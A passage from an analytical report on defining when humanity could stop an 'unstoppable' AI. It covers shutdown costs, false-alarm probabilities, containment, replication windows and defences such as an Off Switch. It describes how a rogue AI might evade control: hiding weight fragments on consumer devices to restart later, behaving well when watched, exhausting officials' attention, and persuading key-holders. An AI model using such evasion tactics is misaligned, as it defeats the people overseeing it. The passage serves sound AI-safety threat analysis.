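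A dollar limit on the cost people would bear to stop an AI means little unless its author also specifies how to calculate that cost. Estimates vary widely even for internet shutdowns that have already happened. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts the worldwide cost for that year at $19.7 billion, from 212 shutdowns in 28 countries. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* page, in early 2026, put the loss of GDP over the previous twelve months at about $83 million, less than a two-hundredth as much. The two cover slightly different periods, and Top10VPN includes social media blocks and severe slowdowns as well as full blackouts.

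Iran also shows how a spare connection can push a government towards a more harmful measure. In September 2026, a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink, a satellite internet service, spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) read this mainly as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals. It also pointed out that terminals with batteries or generators might stay online anyway. People trying to isolate an AI could likewise accept the harm of a power cut and still leave some links open.

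The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gives some idea of how disruptive a power cut can be. Both countries' mainland grids collapsed in about 90 seconds and lost their entire load. The *28 April 2025 Blackout* page from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control. Restoring the system took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Power Peak Digest noted that some early attempts to restart power stations failed. *Blackout in Spain* records that only 55% of Spain's supply was back by 22:55, more than ten hours after the failure.

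Officials initially reported eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over the following two days, particularly among women aged 85 and over. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. They found no increase in Portugal. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, with an interval that included zero.

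Spain has about 48.6 million people, so 167 deaths is 3.4 per million. At the same rate, one short blackout affecting eight billion people would kill about 27,000. Treating a three-month power cut as ninety such blackouts gives about 2.5 million deaths, which is probably far too low, because hospitals would run out of fuel for their generators and cities would run out of clean water and food. Restarting the power would also be harder. Spain was partly reconnected to the rest of Europe's grid within about three hours, but after a worldwide shutdown no country would have a neighbour with a working grid.

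Lack of food may cause most of the deaths in a long shutdown, and we can learn almost nothing about that from the ten-hour power cut in Iberia. Jehn and colleagues (2025) modelled how global shocks, including the loss of infrastructure to cyberattacks, would affect the food supply, and Gruetzemacher cites their work as evidence that supply chains are fragile. Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says that no state has acted on such research. Anyone setting a ceiling near the level of a worldwide power cut is therefore relying on models of an event that has never happened.

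### Acceptance, survival and worth

An author could set the ceiling at the greatest harm that people would accept. This suits the practical reading, because a measure that nobody will order cannot stop anything. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare food and medical supplies because leaders who expect a shutdown to do manageable harm are more likely to order one. But what people would accept is hard to know in advance and depends on who is asked. Iran's shutdown was acceptable to the officials who ordered it and had kept their own connections, but it may not have been acceptable to the people who lost their incomes.

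On the strict reading, a limit based on what costs people would accept raises a further difficulty, because people can agree on an aim and still reject every means of achieving it. They might all want the AI gone but refuse to cut the power. If the criterion assumes they would agree to any measure that would work, acceptance no longer limits the costs. The author has to specify whether the assumed agreement covers only the aim or also the means.

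A second option is to allow any effort that humanity could survive. This comes closest to the original definition, since it excludes only efforts that would defeat their own purpose, and it depends less on politics. But a plan that killed four billion people and left the other four billion able to rebuild would then count as proof that humans could stop the AI. That may be acceptable in a measure of AI capability, but it would be a poor basis for telling a regulator that a system is safe to release.

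Whether people survive a measure also depends on how long it has to last. Gruetzemacher observes that people could be sure of keeping an AI contained by leaving some restrictions in place forever, for example by restoring the power but never reconnecting the computer networks. Humans lived without these networks until a few decades ago, but an author who uses this ceiling needs to establish whether today's population could feed itself without them.

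The third option is to allow a measure if it is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, e the chance that the measure would work if it is, L the loss that success would avert, and C the cost of the measure. If L and C are in the same units, acting is justified when:

p × e × L > C

The left-hand side is the ceiling, the most that people should be willing to give up for that measure. Suppose an AI may be about to kill all eight billion people, and officials are considering three measures. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

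| Measure | Chance of working | Cost in deaths | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing cloud regions | 5% | 20,000 | 0.005% |
| Shutting down the internet | 20% | 2 million | 0.125% |
| Shutting down power grids for months | 50% | 400 million | 10% |

If the threat is real, the power shutdown has a 50% chance of saving eight billion people, which is four billion lives on average. The shutdown would kill 400 million people, a tenth of that number, so it is worthwhile if the threat is more than 10% likely to be real.

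A measure can pass this test without being the best choice. At a probability of 12%, the power shutdown would save 480 million lives on average and kill 400 million people, a net gain of 80 million lives. The internet shutdown would save 192 million and kill 2 million, a net gain of 190 million. Officials who could choose only one should shut down the internet, unless the probability were above about 17%, when the power shutdown would be better.

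A measure can also be worth trying even if it doesn't make the AI stoppable. Suppose people count as able to stop an AI only if they have at least a 90% chance of success. The power shutdown has only a 50% chance of working, so if no better measure existed, the AI would count as unstoppable. People would still be right to try the shutdown, given good enough evidence of the threat. The ceiling determines which measures count, and the required chance of success determines whether any of them is good enough.

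If the definition of unstoppable includes this third ceiling, an AI that transformed the Earth harmlessly would count as unstoppable even if people could switch it off with a telephone call. L would be zero for such an AI, so no measure to stop it would be worth taking. If L includes everyone who might ever live, it can justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and the ceiling has little effect. It is safer to use the rule to choose a fixed ceiling, such as ten million deaths, and apply that number to every AI, harmful or not.

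### How false alarms and doubt lower the ceiling

In a real emergency, officials would not know whether the threat was genuine. Suppose that one alarming incident in 1,000 is a real attempt at takeover. A warning system detects 90% of the real attempts and also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other incidents. Out of 100,000 incidents, 100 would be real and the system would detect 90 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real would be:

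90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8.3%

After a single alarm, with a 50% chance of success, officials should accept at most about 330 million deaths to try to save eight billion people. If they knew that the threat was real, they should accept up to four billion. The power shutdown in the example would kill 400 million people, so it would be justified if they were certain but not after one alarm, even though the warning system is rather good.

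Nobody has a good estimate of these probabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still hard to tell when an AI model is likely enough to undermine control that precautions should be mandatory. Officials who have seen several false alarms may also trust the next one less, which would lower their ceiling further. An AI could exploit this by behaving well when watched, or by causing harmless incidents until officials stop paying attention.

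Gruetzemacher proposes that people use a class of measures when the damage from an incident reaches roughly the damage the measures would do. Under the cost rule, this is right only if the threat is certain and the measure is sure to work. If the threat has a 10% chance of being real and the measure has a 50% chance of working, the loss would have to be more than twenty times the damage done by the measure to justify using it. He addresses doubt separately by requiring very high confidence and the highest political authorisation before any Class 2 measure. He also considers automatic shutdowns generally unsuitable for that class because a false alarm could be so destructive.

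Some lawyers would put less weight on the probability. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI even though nobody knows how likely it is to cause extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing preventive measures when the harm could be irreversible. The principle works best for measures that do little harm themselves, such as safety rules adopted years ahead. It helps much less with a decision about a worldwide power cut, which could also cause serious and irreversible harm, so caution would count against both acting and waiting.

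A criterion can avoid much of this by assuming that the coalition knows the threat is real, which sets p to 1. This assumption suits a measure of what an AI could do against fully informed opponents. It would be misleading in an emergency plan, because people who could stop an AI if they were certain of the threat may not become certain in time. If a second independent check, as reliable as the first, also indicated a threat, the probability in the example would rise from 8.3% to about 89%, and the power shutdown would easily be justified. But if the check took three days and officials had only two days to act, they would have to decide while the probability was still 8.3%.

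## Choosing what counts as stopping it, and by when

A criterion for stopping an AI has to specify what people would need to stop, how quickly, and for how long. Otherwise, two people who agree on who would try to stop the AI and how much harm they would accept could still disagree about whether the attempt had worked. One might be satisfied when the last computer running the AI shut down, while the other might want to see whether the AI came back once people switched the computers on again.

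### The software, the process and the effects

People could aim to stop the AI's software, the wider process that the software has started, or the effects it has already had on the world. Critch and Krueger's definition concerns the AI's impact, but they don't say exactly how far that extends. The choice affects the verdict in cases such as these:

| Case | Software | Process | Effects so far |
|---|---|---|---|
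| The owner switches off an AI after it has released a pathogen | Stopped | The epidemic continues | Deaths are permanent |
| Dormant copies would restart if networks returned | Survives, but isn't running | Halted for now | People can repair some of the damage |
| Society cannot do without an AI service | People could delete it | Would end, along with vital supplies | People have lost skills and need years to regain them |

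Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that stopping the source of a harm can leave its earlier consequences in place. If the criterion applied only to the software, a working off switch would make the AI in the pathogen case stoppable, however many people the epidemic went on to kill. Requiring people to undo the effects would make hardly any deadly AI stoppable, because nobody can bring back the dead. It makes more sense to ask whether people could end the epidemic, which also fits the original definition.

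It can be hard to tell where a process ends. Critch and Krueger ask in a footnote whether System A has made the Earth unsurvivable if it builds System B and System B does so, but they leave the question open. If an AI's advice starts a war that governments then continue for their own reasons, the case is easy on the strict reading, because people could end the war if they all agreed to. The hard cases are things that would carry on without human help, such as a virus, an automated factory or another AI. A simple rule is to count these as part of the process if the AI designed, made or released them and they would be enough to transform the Earth.

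Tracing what an AI has left behind may take more work than switching it off. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a coding agent that its operators catch scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). By then its code may already be in a product, where it would remain after the agent was shut down. The paper's main answer is to use nothing the agent writes until that work has passed a review. If the operators catch the agent later, they also trace all its work since the last version they trust, remove that work from every build, and check it again. A company with good records could do this, but it would be much harder if an AI had written software all over the world.

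If an AI runs an essential service, people might be unable to stop it within a week but able to stop it within ten years. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a gradual loss of control in which people come to depend on AI, lose their own skills and let oversight weaken. Suppose people rely on an AI this way to distribute food. They could still delete the software, but deliveries would stop too, and the resulting deaths would count against the cost ceiling. They could avoid many of those deaths by first spending several years training staff and building a replacement. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly hold that handing authority to AI amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have lost every realistic way of getting it back.

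### Containment and neutralisation

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into containment, which halts an AI's spread and action, and neutralisation, which removes the threat so that people can safely lift the containment. Containment can succeed even if copies of the AI survive. But he argues that if people reconnect the networks without dealing with those copies, they return to roughly the situation they were in before. The disruption of the shutdown will then have gained them only time.

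The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in January 2003, shows on a small scale how containing a threat differs from neutralising it. Disconnecting an infected computer contained the worm. Restarting the computer removed the worm, which existed only in working memory, but the computer could catch it again once back online. To neutralise the threat to that computer, its owner also had to install a patch for the flaw that let the worm in.

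An AI could prepare for containment in ways that a worm cannot. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits up its weights and hides the pieces on many people's phones and home computers, along with a small program that monitors the news. When people appear to be relaxing the restrictions, the program restarts the AI with a prompt that the AI prepared in advance. He admits that running an AI across so many devices might be very slow. But the revived AI would know how its first attempt had failed, so it might be harder to stop the second time. People would also struggle to tell whether they had removed every copy, because a dormant copy shows no activity.

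Neutralisation should be easier if nothing is trying to prevent it. Gruetzemacher gives the example of many AI systems whose interactions have accidentally gone out of control. People might only have to disable the mechanism through which the systems coordinate, then restart them in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. An AI that opposes its removal might still be running while confined and could deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it. Short of never reconnecting the networks, he thinks the most reliable remedy is to replace all the network and computing equipment.

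Containing an AI requires less of people than neutralising it, so an AI has to be more capable to count as unstoppable under a criterion that requires only containment. An AI that people could confine but never remove would count as stoppable under that criterion but not under one that requires neutralisation, unless the author also specified how long the confinement had to last.

### How long a stop has to last

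The test involves two periods. The first is the time available to stop the AI. The second, the holding period, begins once people have stopped the AI and lasts as long as it stays stopped. Whoever specifies the test has to choose a minimum length for the holding period.

Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malware, shows why the test should say how long a system must stay stopped. Police forces from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers in January 2021, but it was active again by November. That counts as stopping Emotet if the required period is six months, but not if it is a year.

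Permanent containment is harder to judge. A permanent loss of computer networks could be seen as a lasting change that the AI had brought about, and Critch and Krueger don't count merely altering an AI's impact as stopping it. But losing a technology only a few decades old would change the Earth far less than humanity has. People also accept permanent containment elsewhere. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and few people would say that humanity has failed to stop it, even though laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep samples of the virus.

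Those samples cannot plan an escape, however, and permanent containment of an AI would have to keep working year after year. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar point about the period before a disaster, when AI systems already have enough access and ability to cause one and only safeguards hold it off. Apollo, a company that tests AI models for deception, considers this condition unstable because each change in the systems or their uses is another roll of the dice. If containment had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it would last a century would be:

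0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

For containment to have a 90% chance of lasting a century, its failure rate could be no higher than about 0.1% a year. A rate of about 1% a year would give the same chance of lasting ten years.

Governments have kept some regions offline for years. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Deliberately forgotten*, report that indefinite internet shutdowns are becoming more common each year, as those responsible try to disconnect entire populations permanently. This is evidence that a determined authority can maintain a restriction for a long time, though people are much easier to cut off than an AI with copies in many countries. It can also be unclear when a shutdown has ended. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* describes cases in Myanmar and Ethiopia, where damaged equipment makes it harder to tell when people have regained meaningful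 access. A criterion should therefore specify what would count as the end of containment, such as the AI acting again on any computer outside a secure laboratory.

On balance, indefinite containment should count as stopping an AI if people could maintain it for the whole holding period, with the required probability of success and within the cost ceiling. Whether containment counts then depends mostly on the length of that period. A month would be too short, because an AI could wait it out, and a thousand years would be too long, because nobody can predict whether governments would still be enforcing a rule by then. Ten or twenty years would be long enough to test people's persistence and short enough for forecasters to reason about.

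### Grading permanence

A criterion could also grade how hard an event is to stop instead of giving a yes or no answer. Apollo's playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) rates losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence depends on how hard it is to prevent the AI from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already begun. The playbook compares this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. Persistence therefore covers the software and the process but leaves out past effects, and a criterion for prepotence should do the same.

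They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that involved a loss of control. Only 12 contained enough detail for them to estimate the economic damage. They then defined three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is relatively easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people could contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | 4 |

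The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, which they adapted from a threshold that US agencies used for national-level cyberattacks. They convert each estimate of damage into a score of up to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, $1 trillion scores 81, and $550 trillion, which represents extinction, scores 100. Stix and colleagues use the same estimate for severity and persistence because the scenarios rarely contain enough information to calculate them separately. They argue that longer disasters generally do more economic damage, but acknowledge that the two measures may not always match. Because one number covers both, their graph cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a milder but permanent one.

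That distinction is essential for prepotent AI, which people cannot stop whether or not it harms them. An AI that took over the planet's industry and kept everyone well fed would be completely persistent but might score close to zero for economic damage. It wouldn't fit the strict grade, which requires maximum severity, or the bounded grade, which requires that people could contain it. Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of their study because its outcome is so uncertain. Their definition of persistence is still useful, but a criterion should measure it in units of time. For example, the criterion could grade an AI by whether people would need a day, a year or twenty years to stop it, with "never" as the highest grade.

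### How long people have to act

A coalition has to notice an event, establish what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening. People can stop an AI in time only if:

detection + verification + agreement + execution < window

If some steps overlap, the shared time counts only once.

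People can fail to detect that a system needs stopping even when its off switch works. Critch and Krueger quote an example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which an automated bottle factory is set to maximize output. A huge stock of unsold bottles bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the machines at any time in those six months, but he didn't know he needed to.

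Suppose that 100 copies of an AI are running outside anyone's control, and that their number doubles every 5 days. After a delay of 30 days, they will have doubled six times:

100 × 2^(30 ÷ 5) = 6,400

The result depends heavily on both the delay and the doubling time:

| Doubling time | After 10 days | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3,200 | 3.3 million | 107 billion |
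| 5 days | 400 | 6,400 | 409,600 |
| 10 days | 200 | 800 | 6,400 |
| 20 days | 141 | 283 | 800 |

The AI would run out of suitable computers long before it made 107 billion copies of itself, so the formula describes only the early stage of growth, when plenty of computers are still left to take over.

To turn these numbers into a window, the author needs to know how many copies the coalition could remove. If the limit is 10,000, the window is the time in which 100 copies become 10,000:

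5 × log₂(10,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 33 days

If the copies doubled twice as fast, the window would be about 17 days. If people could remove ten times as many copies, it would be about 50 days, a gain of only 17 days. Deleting half of the copies would gain people 5 days, because the rest would restore the population with one doubling. Even if people deleted all but one of 6,400 copies, that one could become 6,400 again in about nine weeks if it kept doubling at the same rate.

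Now suppose detection takes 12 days, verification 5, agreement 8 and execution 5. People finish in 30 days, with about three days to spare. On the strict reading, agreement takes no time, so they finish in 22 days, when there are about 2,100 copies. If the criterion also assumes that everyone knows about the AI from the start, they need only the 5 days for execution, and there are 200 copies when they finish. Critch and Krueger's definition assumes sudden agreement but doesn't specify when it happens, so anyone writing a criterion has to decide which of these delays to include.

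The example also gives a date on which the AI becomes unstoppable. Since execution takes 5 days, people have to begin it by about day 28. After that, even sudden agreement among all of humanity would come too late. If the copies would go on to transform the Earth, the prepotent deployment event happens on day 28, four weeks after the AI escaped.

Agreement can take a long time even within one government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Before recommending a response, they had to work out what the attack meant for national security and discuss the options. A worldwide response would require other governments to do the same and then agree with one another.

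Making some decisions in advance can save time. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidental losses of control, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. These remove most of the delay from verifying the problem and agreeing on a response, but they risk acting on a false alarm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* explains that reviewing an agent's code before anyone can use it has a similar advantage. The code cannot do harm while it waits for approval, so a slow review delays the product's release rather than the response to an emergency.

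### Windows that shrink, and detection that depends on luck

The window can shorten without any visible change in the AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a treaty in which two countries pause AI development. If one secretly resumes, the other has to find out and restart its own work before it loses its lead. In the paper's main example, the leading country has 12 months to do this at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. Neither country's AI has improved by then, but both countries have kept adding computers, so a secret programme can advance faster. A contained AI could gain in the same way. If the world's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, there would be sixteen times as much of it when a dormant copy became active two years later.

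Gan also treats detection as partly a matter of luck. If inspectors would find a violation at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within a window of w months is:

1 − e^(−mw)

In his example, the average time to a finding is 31 months, so the chance of finding a violation within a 12-month window is about 32%. That is enough to deter cheating in the model, because a country that breaks the treaty has a lot to lose if the other finds out, but it would be a poor chance of stopping a dangerous AI. For a 90% chance of detection within the window, the average detection time would have to be less than w ÷ 2.3, or about 5.2 months for the 12-month window and 2.5 months for the shorter one, and the other steps would still take time. An author who requires a 90% chance of success therefore can't just put an average detection time into the timing condition.

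### Evidence about spreading and shutdown times

How long people have to stop a spreading AI also depends on how far it can spread. In November 2024, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The paper considered AI agents that escape human control, earn money and use it to obtain computers for more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, and expected authorities to have trouble shutting down a well-hidden network spread over many sites. But its authors disagreed about how large the population would become. Lawful companies might outbid the agents for computer chips, for example, and a larger population would be easier to find.

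This disagreement can determine whether there is a deadline. If the agents could obtain enough computers for only 5,000 copies, a coalition able to remove 10,000 could remove them all at any time. If they could obtain enough for a million, the coalition would have only the 33 days in the example. A small population might also survive indefinitely without being prepotent, because it would never transform the Earth.

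In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks involved in replication, including obtaining resources and copying model weights. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. Models in late 2026 are far more capable, so both studies are now more useful for understanding the obstacles to replication than for judging whether current AI could overcome them.

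Past events suggest that people can often cut connections much faster than they can remove what has spread through them. On the night of 27 January 2011, Egypt's main internet providers disconnected on government orders, and most of the country was offline within about half an hour. The Emotet malware first appeared in 2014, more than six years before the police took over its servers. The two cases differ in many ways. Egypt's government had legal power over a few large companies, while the police had to find criminals in several countries, and nobody treated Emotet as a threat to humanity during those six years. Still, the cases suggest that a criterion requiring neutralisation should allow much more time than one requiring only containment.

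### Deadlines that are too short or too long

The length of the window depends on the AI and on what counts as stopping it, but the author can also set a deadline. A very short deadline would make the criterion useless. If people had to stop an AI within a second, every transformative AI would count as unstoppable, even one with an off switch, because nobody could reach the switch in time. The Slammer worm, which was fairly simple, doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes. People could not have coordinated to stop it that quickly, so it would have counted as unstoppable under a ten-minute deadline, even though network operators brought it under control over the following days.

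Very long deadlines have the opposite problem, because almost any verdict on whether people could stop the AI would be a guess. Someone asked in 1700 whether humanity would ever be able to stop smallpox would have had almost nothing to base an answer on. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. A forecaster considering the next three centuries of AI is no better placed, since people might invent a defence nobody has thought of, or lose the ability to make computers.

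Deadlines between a month and ten years avoid the worst of both problems. An author could also use several deadlines, since an AI that people could stop in ten years but not in one would need a different response from an AI that they could never stop. A long deadline would matter for the food-distribution AI because people could use the time to build a replacement. If an AI's copies double every five days, a ten-year deadline would make little difference, because people would lose the chance to stop them after a month.

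### Who counts as "concurrently existing"

The phrase "concurrently existing" in Critch and Krueger's definition could refer to the people alive when someone deploys the AI, or to the people alive at any later moment. An AI deployed in 2030 is unstoppable on the first interpretation if the people alive in 2030 could never stop it, while the second also requires that their descendants could never stop it.

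Some of Critch and Krueger's wording favours the second interpretation. They write that after a prepotent AI's deployment, humanity has "no further ability" to stop or reverse its impact, which seems to rule out success by future generations too. But under this interpretation, nobody could confirm that an AI was prepotent, because someone might discover how to stop it a hundred years later. A forecasting question with this wording might never have a definite answer.

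If only the people alive at deployment count, a ninety-year plan would, oddly, fail because nearly all of its original participants would die before the end, even if their children were ready to finish the work. An effort completed within one generation can also depend on earlier ones. The World Health Organization's intensified smallpox programme ran from 1967 until the last natural case ten years later, so people alive at the same time carried it out, but they relied on a method of vaccination that was more than 150 years old.

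Setting a deadline removes most of the difficulty. The author can then count everyone alive at any time between the start of the event and the deadline, and any tools they have inherited or could build by then. If the deadline is ten years, the two interpretations will nearly always lead to the same verdict, because almost everyone who could help would already be alive at the start.

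## Choosing which defences to assume, and why the threshold moves with them

Critch and Krueger define an AI as prepotent "relative to humanity", so one society might be able to stop an AI that another could not. They compare such an AI to a virus, where the outcome depends as much on the animal's immune system as on the virus.

Measles shows how much a modest change in defences can matter. Suppose each infected person would pass the virus to 15 others if nobody were immune. If a fraction v of a town's people are immune, each case leads on average to this many new ones:

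15 × (1 − v)

The same virus reaches two towns. In the first, 90% of people are immune, but each case still leads to 1.5 more and the outbreak grows. The outbreak dies out in the second town because 95% of people are immune and each case leads to only 0.75 more.

A criterion for prepotent AI needs to specify a defence baseline, which includes everything from staff who can run a power station by hand to a register of the world's AI chips. How capable an AI must be before nobody could stop it depends on these defences, just as how infectious a virus must be to cause an epidemic depends on who is immune.

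### The threshold as a function

Let P(C, K, W, D) be the set of plans that coalition C could carry out within the cost ceiling K and the window W, using the defence baseline D. Let s(π, a) be the chance that plan π would stop an AI of capability a, and let p be the chance of success that the criterion requires. The capability threshold is:

T(C, K, W, D) = the lowest a for which s(π, a) < p for every π in P(C, K, W, D)

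The threshold is the lowest level of capability at which every plan open to people is too likely to fail. The formula puts capability on a single scale, where a higher number means an AI that is harder to stop. Real systems are difficult to rank this way, since one might be excellent at designing viruses but poor at hiding. The window also depends partly on the AI, so W here means the time the author allows.

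Assuming a wider coalition, a higher ceiling on deaths, a longer window or a stronger baseline leaves every existing plan available and may add new ones. For example, people who may accept up to ten million deaths can still choose a plan that kills nobody, and people who have a year can still finish in a week. If the old plans work as well as before, the threshold rises or stays the same. For the coalition, this holds only on the strict reading.

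The threshold often stays put because a plan has to meet several conditions at once. The figures in this table are invented, and so is the scale of capability:

| Plan | Deaths it would cause | Days needed | Works against AIs up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing cloud regions | 20,000 | 2 | Level 3 |
| Shutting down the internet | 2 million | 10 | Level 5 |
| Shutting down power grids | 400 million | 20 | Level 8 |

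With a ceiling of one million deaths and a window of 5 days, people could only close cloud regions, so the threshold is level 4. Raising the ceiling to ten million doesn't change the threshold, because an internet shutdown would take more than 5 days. Extending the window to 10 days without raising the ceiling doesn't change it either, because the shutdown would kill more than one million people. Making both changes permits the shutdown and raises the threshold to level 6. An author who tried the changes one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

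Better defences can add a row to this table or improve the numbers in an existing one. If network operators practised until they could shut down the internet in 4 days, the higher ceiling alone would raise the threshold to level 6.

### How a new defence can lower the threshold

The coalition, the ceiling and the window only determine which plans count. Widening them adds plans that people can ignore, so it cannot make an old plan less likely to work. A new defence could, because it changes the world in which the AI operates, and the AI may be able to use it too once people have installed it.

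Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the machinery for halting dangerous AI worldwide, and they list its security among the open problems. Someone might hack the switch or use it to seize power, and a misaligned AI might use it to shut off other AI systems. If people were relying on those systems to find rogue copies, they would lose that defence.

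Tools that hunt for rogue AI carry a similar risk. Gruetzemacher expects that a hunter would need to be about as unconstrained as the AI it was chasing, so if it malfunctioned, people might have to deal with both. He also wants automatic circuit breakers that disconnect systems by default if anything compromises the breakers. That would keep an AI from staying online by disabling a breaker, but an AI that wanted to cause a blackout could do so by damaging one.

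*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the "AI ecosystem" more resilient so that the United States can get through a dangerous period without slowing its technology. If that meant data centres that kept running through an attack, a rogue AI inside them would also be harder to shut down.

An AI may also learn of a defence and prepare for it. Gruetzemacher expects a sophisticated rogue AI to develop countermeasures against containment, and thinks that one expecting to be replaced soon might take significant risks. If governments announced in 2028 that a new shutdown system would start operating in 2030, an AI might act in 2029, even with a poor chance of success.

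He also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI from trying to take over. Deterrence could prevent a disaster, but it doesn't raise the threshold, because it affects whether the AI tries, not whether people could stop it. A deterred AI might still not count as prepotent, because it would never transform the Earth, which is the other half of the definition.

An author can allow for these effects by judging all the defences together, against an AI that knows about them. Cryptographers testing a cipher similarly assume that the enemy knows exactly how it works and lacks only the key.

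### Defences that don't depend on outsmarting the AI

Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of resilience. The first keeps recovery possible, though extremely difficult, in cases where it would otherwise be impossible. He suggests that experts list every condition needed for people to regain control, and then secure each one. For example, autonomous robots could need regular authorisation from a computer that humans control. The robot's hardware would check for a cryptographic signature and cut the motors if none arrived. An AI that had taken over the robot's software still couldn't forge the signature, so people could stop the robot by withholding it.

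In his other example, every large power station would keep a physical shutdown control that hacking could not bypass, and restarting the station would require two people to prove their identity on site. He credits Geist and Moon (2025), two RAND researchers, with the idea that defenders can rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe a method that starts with "primitives", basic facts of physics or mathematics that a defence can rest on. Protocols combine the primitives, working practices keep the protocols usable, and a threat model specifies what the attacker can do. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. The more capable AIvan is assumed to be, the more Alice and Bob do to protect the message,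 including taking their keys offline, shielding their equipment and changing to stronger encryption.

The last step is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. Suppose Alice shifts each letter of a five-letter word by its own random amount. The ciphertext could stand for any five-letter word with equal probability, and no amount of intelligence would reveal which one she meant. AIvan would have to steal the pad or persuade someone to hand it over.

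Persuasion is uncertain, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose making it harder by requiring several people to approve an action. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one key-holder and needs three. If the attempts are independent, its chance is:

0.2³ = 0.8%

But if it could try a hundred separate groups of three, its chance of succeeding at least once would be:

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

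The defence works much better if people report the early attempts, and less well if one forged emergency could convince all three key-holders at once.

A reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, objects that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. The reply adds that strengthening the world's infrastructure could take years, that few governments yet see the need, and that an AI might invent weapons nobody had prepared for. But it accepts that such defences would have a great advantage if they worked, because they would protect against anyone's AI, including models anyone can download.

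The history of broken safeguards is a good reason not to assume that any safeguard would hold forever. It is a weaker objection to Vermeer and Heitzenrater's claim that defences can use up an attacker's resources, delay it and expose it. An author can include such a defence by adding the delay to the window, so a defence that would hold up an AI for ten days makes the window ten days longer.

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on protective technology alone, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Gruetzemacher proposes monitoring the equipment used to engineer organisms, which would make it harder for an AI to obtain such a weapon.

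### What an Off Switch would need

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. Their Off Switch is a set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. It could have several levels, so governments could stop one kind of activity without stopping others.

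Such a switch would keep AI capability from reaching the threshold by halting development, and would raise the threshold itself by letting people find and shut down running systems. An author should treat these effects separately, because a ban on training new models does little to stop one that has already escaped.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 measures and grade how ready each one is. They found no technological obstacle to 15 of them, thought that 12 would take significant effort, and rated 8 as lacking even a working prototype. These are some of the measures:

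| Aim | No technological obstacle | Significant effort | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
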